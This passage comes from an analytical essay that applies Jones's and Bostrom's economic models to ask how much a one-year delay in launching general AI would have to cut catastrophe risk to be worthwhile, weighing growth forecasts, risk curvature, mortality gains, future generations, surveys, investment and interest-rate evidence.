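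With 30% growth and γ = 2, the break-even falls from 0.25 points to 0.15 points when the present risk is 5%, and reaches zero when that risk is about 13%. Under Acemoglu's forecast, it reaches zero when the present risk is only about 0.15%, because the benefits of launching a year earlier are worth so little compared with a year of life.

A positive break-even does not by itself mean that people should launch at all. With 30% growth, γ at 2 and a present risk of 10%, launching now is slightly better than launching next year at the same risk, and the break-even is 0.05 points. But the go/no-go cutoff is about 6%, so never launching would be better than either. A delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.9% would pass the one-year test, but launching would still be worse than never launching. Anyone who uses the one-year test should therefore also check that the risk is below the cutoff, or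 that further waiting could bring it there.

### Which curvature to use

Economists infer γ from how people save, invest and respond to risk, and the estimates differ widely. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how households' spending changes over time. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they found a mean of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that the values economists choose for their models are systematically higher than the estimates. That is a reason to take the γ = 1 column seriously, even though Jones prefers higher values, as do Growiec and Prettner.

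*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, puts measured curvature (γ) at around 1.5 and adds an argument from investing. A γ of 1 corresponds to the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, which many investors find too risky, perhaps because it is so sensitive to mistaken probabilities. Estimates of catastrophe risk can be mistaken too, but this is mainly a reason for caution about the probabilities. It does not show how much less a rich person values another dollar.

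Evidence on the value of life suggests lower curvature (a lower γ). Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, shows that a high γ implies that the value people put on their lives rises steeply with income. Studies of labour and product markets find that this value rises by only about 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. In Jones's model, it rises by about 1.2% when γ is 1 and 2.2% when γ is 2. If incomes doubled, a year of life would become more than four times as valuable in dollars in the model with γ at 2, but only about 1.5 times as valuable based on the market studies.

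Kaplow finds even a γ below 1 hard to reconcile with those studies, and regards the conflict as an unexplained anomaly. A much lower γ would also cause problems in Jones's model. With γ at 0.5, permanent growth of 4% or more makes the future infinitely valuable, so the break-even can no longer be calculated.

γ is hard to choose partly because, in the standard utility function, it describes both how people feel about gambling with their income and how they prefer to spread spending over their lives. Growiec and Prettner warn that we may not be able to infer from either how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They also suggest that the few political leaders and AI executives who decide whether to launch may be much less averse to risk than the public. Hammitt (2026), writing about how to weigh costs and benefits for people with different incomes, argues that every method of estimating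 the falling value of extra income needs strong assumptions, so the choice must be a matter of judgement.

Most of the curvature values that economists use for this sort of question fall between 1 and 2, and 1.5 is a reasonable middle figure. Over that range, the break-even for permanent 30% growth varies from 0.25 to 1.33 points, while the break-even for Acemoglu's forecast barely changes. The choice of curvature therefore matters little for people who expect modest growth, but for those who expect explosive growth it matters more than whether growth reaches 10% or 30%.

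## Counting longer lives and future generations

The income calculations leave out longer lives and future generations, which GDP does not measure. General AI might cure diseases or slow ageing, so a delay could lead to deaths as well as lost income. A catastrophe would prevent every later generation from existing. Including either consideration can change the result more than the choice of growth forecast does. The prospect of longer lives is mostly a reason to build general AI sooner, and the risk to future generations is mostly a reason to delay it.

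### Cutoffs when AI halves mortality

Jones runs the go/no-go model a second time with an AI that also lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. In the model, that raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Cutoff, 10% growth | Same, with halved mortality | Cutoff, infinite income | Same, with halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
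| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, longer lives account for nearly all of the 29% cutoff. If AI halved mortality but left growth at its usual 2%, the same formula would still give a cutoff of about 26%.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra income affects welfare through the utility function, and when γ is 2, even infinite income makes each year of life only a sixth better. But a second century of life adds a hundred years, each worth at least as much as a year now.

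Each extra year of life may still be worth somewhat less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But the curvature he uses for years of life, taken from health economics, is only 0.26, compared with 1 to 2 for income, so extra years lose value more slowly than extra income does.

### The break-even with halved mortality

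Jones does not apply the mortality gain to a delay, but the one-year formulas can easily be extended to include it. If general AI would halve mortality, a one-year delay means that an additional 0.5% of people die. Jones treats the certain death of 0.5% of people as equivalent to a 0.5% chance that everyone dies. The delay must therefore cut the risk that everyone dies by 0.5 percentage points to make up for those deaths, before counting any lost income.

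Adding the income gives the break-even:

- γ = 1: 0.005 + (g − 0.02) ÷ (6 + g/0.015)
- γ = 2: 0.005 + [(g − 0.02) ÷ (0.015 + g)] ÷ [467 − 1/(0.015 + g)]

The discount rate is 0.015 instead of the earlier 0.02 because people who live longer discount the future less. With 30% growth and γ = 2, the lost income is worth 0.89 of 463 years of consumption, or 0.19 percentage points. This brings the total to 0.69 percentage points.

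| Growth with AI | γ = 1, income only | γ = 1, halved mortality | γ = 2, income only | γ = 2, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points extra for ten years | 0.0026 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 3.5% a year | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 10% a year | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 30% a year | 1.33 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The ratio of the highest break-even to the lowest falls from 100 to 1.4 when γ is 2, and from about 500 to about 3 when γ is 1. Someone who expects general AI to halve mortality would therefore get a similar answer from almost any growth forecast.

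Halving mortality also raises the present risk needed to justify waiting a year when waiting wouldn't reduce that risk. With 30% growth and γ at 2, the threshold rises from 13% to about 35%.

The first row of the table combines two assumptions that may not belong together. Jones expects lower mortality from an AI powerful enough to bring 10% growth, whereas Acemoglu's forecast deliberately leaves out scientific breakthroughs. An AI could double lifespans while adding only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, because GDP per person does not measure how long people live. But it would be unusual for a technology to be so good at medicine and barely useful elsewhere.

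Modest growth fits better with a modest medical gain. The first term in the formula is the fall in the annual death rate, whatever its size. If AI lowered the death rate by a twentieth, from 1% to 0.95%, the lives lost to a year's delay would add 0.05 percentage points to the break-even, about 20 times as much as Acemoglu's extra income adds. A fall of one part in 400 would add as much as that income. A productivity forecast doesn't include an estimate of the health benefits, so people who use a modest forecast need to estimate them separately.

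Robots and data centres could also multiply output while medicine improved slowly, in which case the income-only columns would be the better guide.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom gets his 97% cutoff by assuming that superintelligence would cut the death rate to about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A much smaller medical gain still gives a high cutoff. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average 40 that people have left, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

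Bostrom then asks when to launch. While people wait, 2.5% of them die each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. The risk of catastrophe falls by a constant percentage each year as safety research advances. If the launch comes after t years, expected remaining life is

40 × (1 − e^(−0.025t)) + 1,400 × e^(−0.025t) × (1 − risk at t).

The first term is the life people have while waiting. The second is the 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and the chance that the launch goes well. The best launch date maximizes the sum of the two.

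| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These are relative falls, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.

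The equation behind the table implies a price for waiting. Another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than

2.5 × (1 − risk) − 0.07 percentage points.

When the risk from launching is low, a year of delay must reduce it by about 2.4 percentage points to break even. At a risk of 20%, the required reduction is 1.9 points, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the launch anyway. It falls to zero at a risk of 97%, which is also the go/no-go cutoff.

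Most of the delays are short because the yearly gain in safety soon drops below the yearly loss from waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year removes about 2 points, barely more than the loss from waiting, so people should wait only eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, the same rate of progress removes half a point, and they should launch at once. If the risk falls by 90% a year, a year or two of waiting removes most of it. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

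Discounting lengthens the best delay, since most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting at 3% a year raises it from eight months to 2.6 years.

Bostrom also considers a better life after the launch, which favours launching earlier, but only up to a limit. With 3% discounting and the same rate of safety progress, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 15%. If life would be twice as good afterwards, they should launch at 25%, and if it would be ten times as good, at 32%. However good life became, the figure could not pass 34%. When life after the launch is that good, it accounts for almost everything people value, and a failed launch threatens their chance of reaching it as much as dying beforehand does. This model can represent faster growth only as a better quality of life, so the growth forecast soon stops mattering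 here too.

In another version, safety research can speed up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan in many of Bostrom's scenarios is then to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

### How many people die in a year of waiting

Bostrom's figure of 2.4 points a year is too high for a short delay. By his own count, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of a world population of a little over eight billion, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model.

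The gap arises because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year. To produce an average of 40 remaining years, that chance must be 1 in 40. In reality, most deaths occur in old age, so a 30-year-old who may expect 45 more years has far less than a 1-in-45 chance of dying this year. Anyone who survives the wait would still get the full benefit of rejuvenation, so the main loss from a short delay is the lives of those who die during it.

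With actual deaths, the loss from a year's delay is 0.75 minus 0.07, or about 0.7 percentage points. This changes Bostrom's recommendations a good deal. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people now alive would age during such a long wait and die at a higher rate. With a death rate of 1% a year, the best delay is between eight and nine years. The short delay recommended in this case therefore results from the simplified death rate.

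The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay also depends on age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting a year doesn't reduce that person's expected lifespan, and any reduction in risk would justify the wait. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year would want the delay to reduce the risk by nearly 5 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off, many of whom are old or ill, would favour an earlier launch.

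### Objections to counting only life expectancy

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they may care about besides long and pleasant lives, such as their descendants or humanity's survival. Haggstrom doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching.

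Bostrom answered similar criticism on LessWrong. He does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, but thinks it may be part of a better one and is worth working out separately. He also argues that whoever makes the decision needs to understand the trade-offs, as a patient does before surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the point about consent, because most people could not refuse the launch of general AI the way a patient can refuse an operation.

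Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments give little weight to people who have not yet been conceived. The reader pointed out that governments do give them some weight, for example when they plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years.

The sharpest objection is that the calculation behind the 97% risk would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. This follows because Bostrom allows, in a footnote, that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. Bostrom replied that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people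 at random and allowing a technology to develop, and that random killing would leave very unequal outcomes even if everyone started with the same chance.

The critic replied that if 97% of people were killed, the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild, whereas a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should therefore think the chance of extinction is worse. This is a strong reason not to treat 97% as a limit on acceptable risk.

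The objection also affects the break-evens for a delay. Jones grants that many people would not treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that his cutoffs might then be too high. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives reasons for the difference. Extinction would also destroy human history, heritage and a possibly glorious future, and people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but that does not protect against extinction. Someone who considers extinction twice as bad as the sum of the individual deaths should halve the break-evens in the table, so that half a point becomes a quarter.

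### Medical progress without general AI

The medical loss from delaying general AI includes only the gains that people would not get without it. Jones's examples of existing medical uses of AI are protein folding, drug discovery and reading scans, all of which narrow AI can do. Suppose such tools would lower the death rate from 1% to 0.8% during a delay, while general AI would lower it to 0.5%. The lives lost by waiting would then add 0.3 percentage points to the break-even, instead of the 0.5 they would add without those tools.

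Bostrom doubts that AI short of general AI would lower mortality quickly, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Suppose narrow AI has designed a heart drug that needs four more years of trials. A pause in general AI would not delay the drug. But it would treat only one disease, so even if it were very successful, it would barely change the overall death rate.

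Trials would also slow treatments developed by general AI, but this changes the calculation for a delay only slightly. If mortality began to fall ten years after the launch instead of immediately, launching a year later would still postpone the fall by a year. In Jones's model, with 30% growth and γ at 2, discounting for the ten-year wait lowers the mortality part of the break-even only from 0.5 to about 0.43 points.

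Slow trials would do more to reduce the loss from delaying general AI if they were the main limit on medical progress. If narrow AI could already supply more promising drugs than hospitals could test, additional candidates from general AI would have to wait for testing. General AI would have a large advantage only if it could make trials faster or pick drugs that failed less often.

Effective treatments for ageing would change the calculation most. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without general AI. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they would face in ten years at today's rates. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he models safety progress in great detail. This gap matters because the answer could move the best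 launch date by decades. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow so far but that AI might speed it up even without full general superintelligence.

He also considers that specialised AI might make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping more people produce biological weapons. A higher death rate during the delay would increase the harm from waiting, just as better medicine would reduce it.

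### Counting everyone who might ever live

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations aside. He notes that in 2003 he counted everyone who might ever exist and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

This calculation doesn't depend on a growth forecast. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people might eventually settle much of the surrounding space. If a future of a billion years is at stake, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or a delay of 10 million years. The 2003 argument uses this reasoning to justify a delay of over 10 million years for each percentage point. A one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points. Explosive growth makes no practical difference, because people would still reach the same wealth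 and have almost the whole billion years to enjoy it.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the longtermist argument was originally about risks that would end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a huge asteroid. An AI that killed everyone, by contrast, might survive and spread through space. This weakens the argument only for someone who would value what such an AI did with the future, since human descendants would be lost in either case.

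Doubts that the future will last so long are more damaging. If some unrelated disaster had a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, the expected future would be about 1,000 years, and a year's delay could waste at most 0.1% of it. The break-even would be up to 0.1 percentage points, which is a million times higher than with a billion-year future but still small compared with most of the figures for explosive growth.

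### Why less discounting can favour a launch

Jones also gives more weight to the future, and the effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite income, γ = 2 and no change in mortality, discounting the future less lowers the go/no-go cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, since a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, discounting less raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%.

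Jones's 91% compares launching AI with never launching it, so the rise only seems to contradict the 2003 argument. In the model, births stay in proportion to the population, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When people barely discount the future, the faster growth becomes enormously valuable. Jones gives a second example to show that the result does not need permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population doubles, and with no discounting the cutoff is 50%. This supports the direction of the result, though 50% is far below 91%.

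The same lower discounting has a much smaller effect on a one-year delay. With 30% growth and γ at 2, the break-even falls from 0.25 to 0.07 points if mortality stays the same, and from 0.69 to 0.51 if AI halves it. With halved mortality, the break-even stays near half a point because the model never replaces the people who die while waiting or the descendants they would have had, which leaves the population 0.5% smaller in every later century.

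If the number of births is fixed instead, deaths during the delay don't affect how many people live later. The loss from delay is then limited, while the future at stake grows as discounting falls, so the break-even drops towards zero. People who cared about the distant future would accept a large risk rather than give up AI for good, but would also wait a long time to make it slightly safer. Jones's result and Bostrom's 2003 argument are therefore compatible.

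Most people probably care about future generations but don't give them the overwhelming weight that a billion-year calculation implies. A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Expected remaining life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

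## Matching risks to forecasts and combining the forecasts

To use a break-even, people must estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and that estimate must be about the same AI as the growth forecast.

### Why large benefits and high risk tend to go together

AI that adds 0.1 percentage points to growth would mostly be a better version of tools firms already use, and few people think such tools could kill everyone. Warnings about extinction usually concern AI that can do research, run organisations and act without supervision. The explosive-growth forecasts assume AI with much the same abilities.

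Jones writes in the introduction to *The A.I. Dilemma* that great wealth and extinction are correlated possibilities, because the AI that could raise living standards most also seems the most likely to threaten human survival. Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, quotes a more tentative version from Jones: "Maybe those two things go together." Nobody has data on the correlation, since neither outcome has happened. The case for it is that an AI able to outdo human researchers would also be hard for humans to supervise.

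Ignoring the correlation can bias the calculation in either direction. With γ at 1.5, the income-only break-even is 0.0026 points for Acemoglu's forecast and 0.42 points for 30% growth. As an invented example, suppose the weaker AI carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the more powerful AI carries a 5% risk, and a year's delay would remove a tenth of either risk.

| | Delay removes 0.001 points (weaker AI) | Delay removes 0.5 points (more powerful AI) |
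|---|---|---|
| Modest benefits, break-even 0.0026 | launch, since the cut is 2.6 times too small | delay, since the cut is 190 times the break-even |
| Explosive benefits, break-even 0.42 | launch, since the cut is 420 times too small | delay, since the cut is 1.2 times the break-even |

The matched pairs, in the top left and bottom right, are both fairly close decisions. The other two pairs look one-sided only because they combine the benefits of one kind of AI with the dangers of another. People who cite Acemoglu to show that a delay would cost little, and then warn about superintelligence, are using the top right pair, while those who promise 30% growth and dismiss extinction as science fiction are using the bottom left.

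### Modest growth does not prove low risk

In simulations of Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, explosive growth takes about 75 years to arrive. Notes from Princeton (2026) on a February talk about the model draw the hopeful conclusion that this slow growth may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks.

Jones no longer finds this reassuring. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking any one link can make a whole chain useless. AI may have to automate nearly everything before growth takes off, but it could do great damage with a single skill, such as hacking.

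In a podcast interview published by McDowell (2026), Jones says that AI able to do everything the best software engineers can do on a computer is either here already or less than five years away. He says much faster growth might take 25 years. He worries about attacks on the electricity grid and the financial system, and about terrorists using AI to design a contagious virus that spreads for a month before anyone has symptoms. The simulations at first made him more optimistic, but he is now probably more worried than a year earlier, partly because of the abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos.

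This argument is good evidence that AI could cause damage, but weaker evidence that it could kill everyone. Wiping out bank balances would cause enormous hardship without ending humanity, and even a very deadly virus might leave survivors. Still, the argument shows that expecting modest growth is not a reason to assume zero risk. Even infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2%, so an AI could be far better than any human at hacking while the economy grew at its usual rate.

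Risk estimates should therefore depend on what an AI can do, and GDP growth is a poor guide to that, especially in the first years. A delay between the danger and the benefits also lowers the break-even. If the whole risk comes at the launch, as in Jones's second model, but 30% growth starts only 25 years later, the break-even in the income-only calculation falls from 1.33 to 1.10 points when γ is 1, and from 0.25 to 0.10 when γ is 2. It falls because the benefits are further away and people will already be richer when they arrive.

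### What economists and forecasters expect

Most people are unsure which forecast is right, so they need to give each one a probability. The broadest recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found a median forecast of 2.5% growth a year. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public.

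The researchers also described three levels of AI that the world might reach by 2030 and asked how likely each was. On average, the economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. The rapid scenario is close to general AI, because in it AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

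Explosive-growth models would predict a huge acceleration in that scenario, but the median economist expected growth of just 3.5% a year by 2050. This would still make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The United States last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001. The economists pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and the decades that firms took to make good use of electricity and computers. Several added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

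Slow adoption can explain only part of the low figure, because firms would have 20 years to adopt the AI. The economists who gave low figures must also expect some tasks to remain bottlenecks, or customers and governments to resist the change.

The economists were far from certain, however, and their 80% interval for growth in the rapid scenario runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, according to the researchers' summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If growth stayed at 7% permanently, the income-only break-even for a one-year delay would be 0.53 points with γ at 1 and 0.16 points with γ at 2. Growth of 1.0% would be below the usual 2%, so a delay would cost no income.

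Some economists mentioned extinction, social collapse and war as reasons why growth might disappoint, so the low forecasts may already allow for disasters. The break-even calculation needs the growth rate if the launch goes well, because it counts a catastrophe separately. Using a forecast that includes disasters would make AI's benefits look too small.

The researchers also tested why the experts disagree. In the survey, differing views about how highly capable AI would affect the economy mattered more than differing views about the pace of AI progress, which Cunningham had argued were the main cause. Based on the median forecasts, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, with growth in each scenario unchanged, would raise expected growth only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. This is approximate because it treats the medians as averages. Impressive new models should therefore change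 these economists' growth forecasts less than many AI developers might expect.

The 14% is the probability of the rapid scenario, not of explosive growth. If the economists' 80% interval leaves a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% in that scenario, the scenario adds only about 1.4 percentage points (0.14 × 0.1) to the overall chance of such growth. The chance of 30% growth would be lower still, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at about 50% by 2100.

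A survey can show what informed people believe, but nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of general AI. The forecasters proved their skill in tournaments where most questions were resolved in far less than 25 years. Opinions may also have changed since February. McKendrick (2026) reports that nearly 1,800 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, endorsed a statement that calls for urgent preparation and says AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. But "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 80%, so the statement is of little help in choosing weights.

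### What companies' investment implies

Another way to estimate what companies expect is to look at what they spend. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) look at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five firms invested a combined $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that the total will reach $1,090 billion in 2027. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

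The calculation is short. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so if $155 billion was just enough to replace what wore out in 2022, the firms owned about $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they invest a total of $2,452 billion. Let X be the factor by which their equipment grows. They have to

1. replace the first year's wear, which costs $155 billion;
2. buy the additional equipment, which costs $620 billion × (X − 1);
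3. replace wear on the larger stock for three more years, which costs 3 × $155 billion × X.

These add up to $2,452 billion when X is about 2.7. In the model, firms want equipment in proportion to productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must also have risen by a factor of 2.7. The sector made up only about 3% of output before the boom, so the rise adds around 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030.

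That is a total of 5 points, or roughly one point a year. It is already about ten times what task-based estimates such as Acemoglu's would give. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two further booms of the same size, which would add 58 points in total by 2030, or roughly 10 points a year. They call this the singularity scenario, but it is still well short of 30% growth.

The two ends of this range rest on very different evidence. Investment up to 2027 implies the first boom, if the companies are right about their future profits. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance for each of the two later booms, because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty. This gives a 25% chance of no further boom, 50% of one and 25% of two. The 25% chance of two further booms therefore comes from their assumption and is not the market's probability of a singularity.

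The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the spending with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when firms built far more capacity than customers wanted. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation as if each firm expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain still ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. If some firms failed, though, less equipment would remain in use and GDP would grow less. Cautious managers could instead invest too little.

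The investment data also do not show how much growth depends on launching general AI, because the companies expect to earn money from existing models as well as future ones, and people would keep the existing models during a delay. The 5 points are still evidence against the lowest growth forecasts.

### What interest rates imply

People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to die soon. Either belief should push up interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, use this to infer whether financial markets expect AI to transform the economy or end humanity. In the standard formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

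impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly chance of extinction.

With impatience of 1% and γ at 1, the interest rate would be 3% if investors were certain of 2% growth and 31% if they were certain of 30% growth. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7%, so investors evidently do not regard explosive growth as certain.

Investors might still think there is a 10% chance of 30% annual growth. A bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years is useful if growth stays near 2%, but nearly worthless to people who have become thousands of times richer. A 10% chance of 30% growth therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%. That raises its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or demand for safe assets. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points, so current rates are stronger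 evidence against a 50% chance than against a 10% chance.

Wachter and Wachter's model shows a similar weakness. AI raises expected growth considerably, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about AI increases demand for safe assets.

Interest rates are even less useful for matching risk to growth. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would lower the price of the same bond by 10% too, since nobody would be alive to collect the money. Yields could rise because investors are more hopeful about growth or more afraid of extinction, and the right response would differ.

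### A worked mixture

None of this evidence establishes a single probability of explosive growth. To see how much the probability matters, suppose there is a 90% chance that general AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth for ten years and a 10% chance that it brings permanent growth of 30%. The 10% is higher than the economists' answers suggest and lower than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

Combining the forecasts means taking the cost of a year's delay and the value of the future in each case from the income-only formulas, multiplying both by the probability of that case, and then adding up the costs and the values separately. All figures are in years of present consumption.

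| | Modest case | Explosive case | Weighted total (90% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay, γ = 1 | 0.0091 | 14 | 1.41 |
| Value of the future, γ = 1 | 350 | 1,050 | 420 |
| Cost of delay, γ = 2 | 0.0082 | 0.875 | 0.095 |
| Value of the future, γ = 2 | 325 | 347 | 327 |

The explosive case has only a 10% chance of occurring, but it accounts for 99% of the expected cost when γ is 1 and 92% when γ is 2.

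The third step depends on where the danger lies. If a delay would lower the risk by the same number of points in both cases, the break-even is the expected cost divided by the expected value of the future:

- γ = 1: 1.41 ÷ 420 = 0.34 points
- γ = 2: 0.095 ÷ 327 = 0.029 points

If only the explosive case is dangerous, a delay can save lives only in that case. The cost must then be divided by the explosive case's share of the expected value, which is 10% of 1,050 or of 347:

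- γ = 1: 1.41 ÷ 105 = 1.34 points
- γ = 2: 0.095 ÷ 34.7 = 0.27 points

These are reductions in the risk of catastrophe if growth turns out to be explosive. For example, when γ is 1, a fall in that risk from 5% to 3.66% would be just enough to justify the delay. The overall probability of catastrophe would fall by only a tenth as much, or 0.134 percentage points, because explosive growth has a 10% chance. Someone who compared this overall fall with the 1.34-point requirement would wrongly reject the delay.

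The probability of explosive growth has very different effects in the two versions:

| Chance of explosive growth | Equal cut in both cases, γ = 1 | Equal cut in both cases, γ = 2 | Cut in explosive case only, γ = 1 | Cut in explosive case only, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.042 | 0.0052 | 1.42 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.029 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.068 | 1.34 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

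If both cases are equally dangerous, raising the chance of explosive growth from 1% to 50% raises the break-even about 24-fold. If the danger exists only in the explosive case, that chance hardly matters unless it is very small, because a delay does almost nothing in the modest case and the decision depends on whether it would be worthwhile in the explosive one. People who make this second assumption can disagree widely about the odds of explosive growth and still agree about whether to wait.

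Jones's argument about weak links suggests a compromise in which the modest case is dangerous, but less so than the explosive one. With γ at 1 and the original probabilities of 90% for the modest case and 10% for the explosive case, each point of risk that a delay removes is worth 3.15 years of consumption in the modest case and 1.05 in the explosive case. A delay that removes one point in the explosive case and nothing in the modest case saves 1.05 years, less than the 1.41 years it loses. If it also removes 0.2 points in the modest case, it saves another 0.63 years and becomes worthwhile. Small risks in the modest case can therefore change the decision, because that case is nine times as likely.

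The explosive case has more influence if general AI also lengthens lives in that case. If general AI halved mortality in the explosive case and did nothing for health in the modest case, the break-even for an equal cut in risk in both cases would rise from 0.34 to 0.56 points when γ is 1, and from 0.029 to 0.10 points when γ is 2.

### Averages that mislead

Averaging the break-evens for each forecast by probability alone is inaccurate when the future is worth more under one forecast than the other. When γ is 1, the future is worth three times as much in the explosive case, so the same cut in risk saves three times as much there. The simple average is 0.9 × 0.0026 + 0.1 × 1.33, or 0.14 points, well under half the correct 0.34 for an equal cut in both cases. When γ is 2, the two futures are worth nearly the same, and the average of 0.027 is close to the correct 0.029.

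Averaging the growth rates goes wrong in the opposite situation. The average of 2.1% and 30%, weighted 90% and 10%, is 4.9%. Putting 4.9% into the formulas gives 0.34 points when γ is 1, which is right because both the cost and the value of the future then rise linearly with growth. When γ is 2, it gives about 0.12 points, four times too much, because the first few points of extra growth then matter most and averaging the rates treats them as certain. It is safer to average the costs and the values of the future separately, then divide.

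The median forecast is the most misleading. In the mixture, the median outcome is Acemoglu's, with a break-even of about 0.0026 points. If the cut is equal in both cases, this break-even is about 130 times too low when γ is 1 and 12 times too low when γ is 2. The median would be the same whether the other 10% of the probability was on 3% growth or 30%.

Surveys can miss unlikely outcomes in two ways. Someone who thinks growth will probably be 2.5%, but might be 30%, may report only the 2.5%. Researchers then take the median of the answers, which ignores how far the highest answers are from the rest. A delay calculation would need each respondent's full range of growth forecasts, including the fastest few percent of outcomes, and the risk they would attach to growth that fast.

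Very small probabilities remain a problem even with the correct average. A 1% chance of 30% growth accounts for 94% of the expected cost of delay when γ is 1, and about half when γ is 2. Yet the available evidence cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

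## Checking whether a delay could reach the break-even

With 30% growth and γ at 1.5, a year's delay must remove 0.42 percentage points of risk to offset the lost income. People who agree on that figure can still disagree widely about how much risk the delay would remove.

### What people say they would accept

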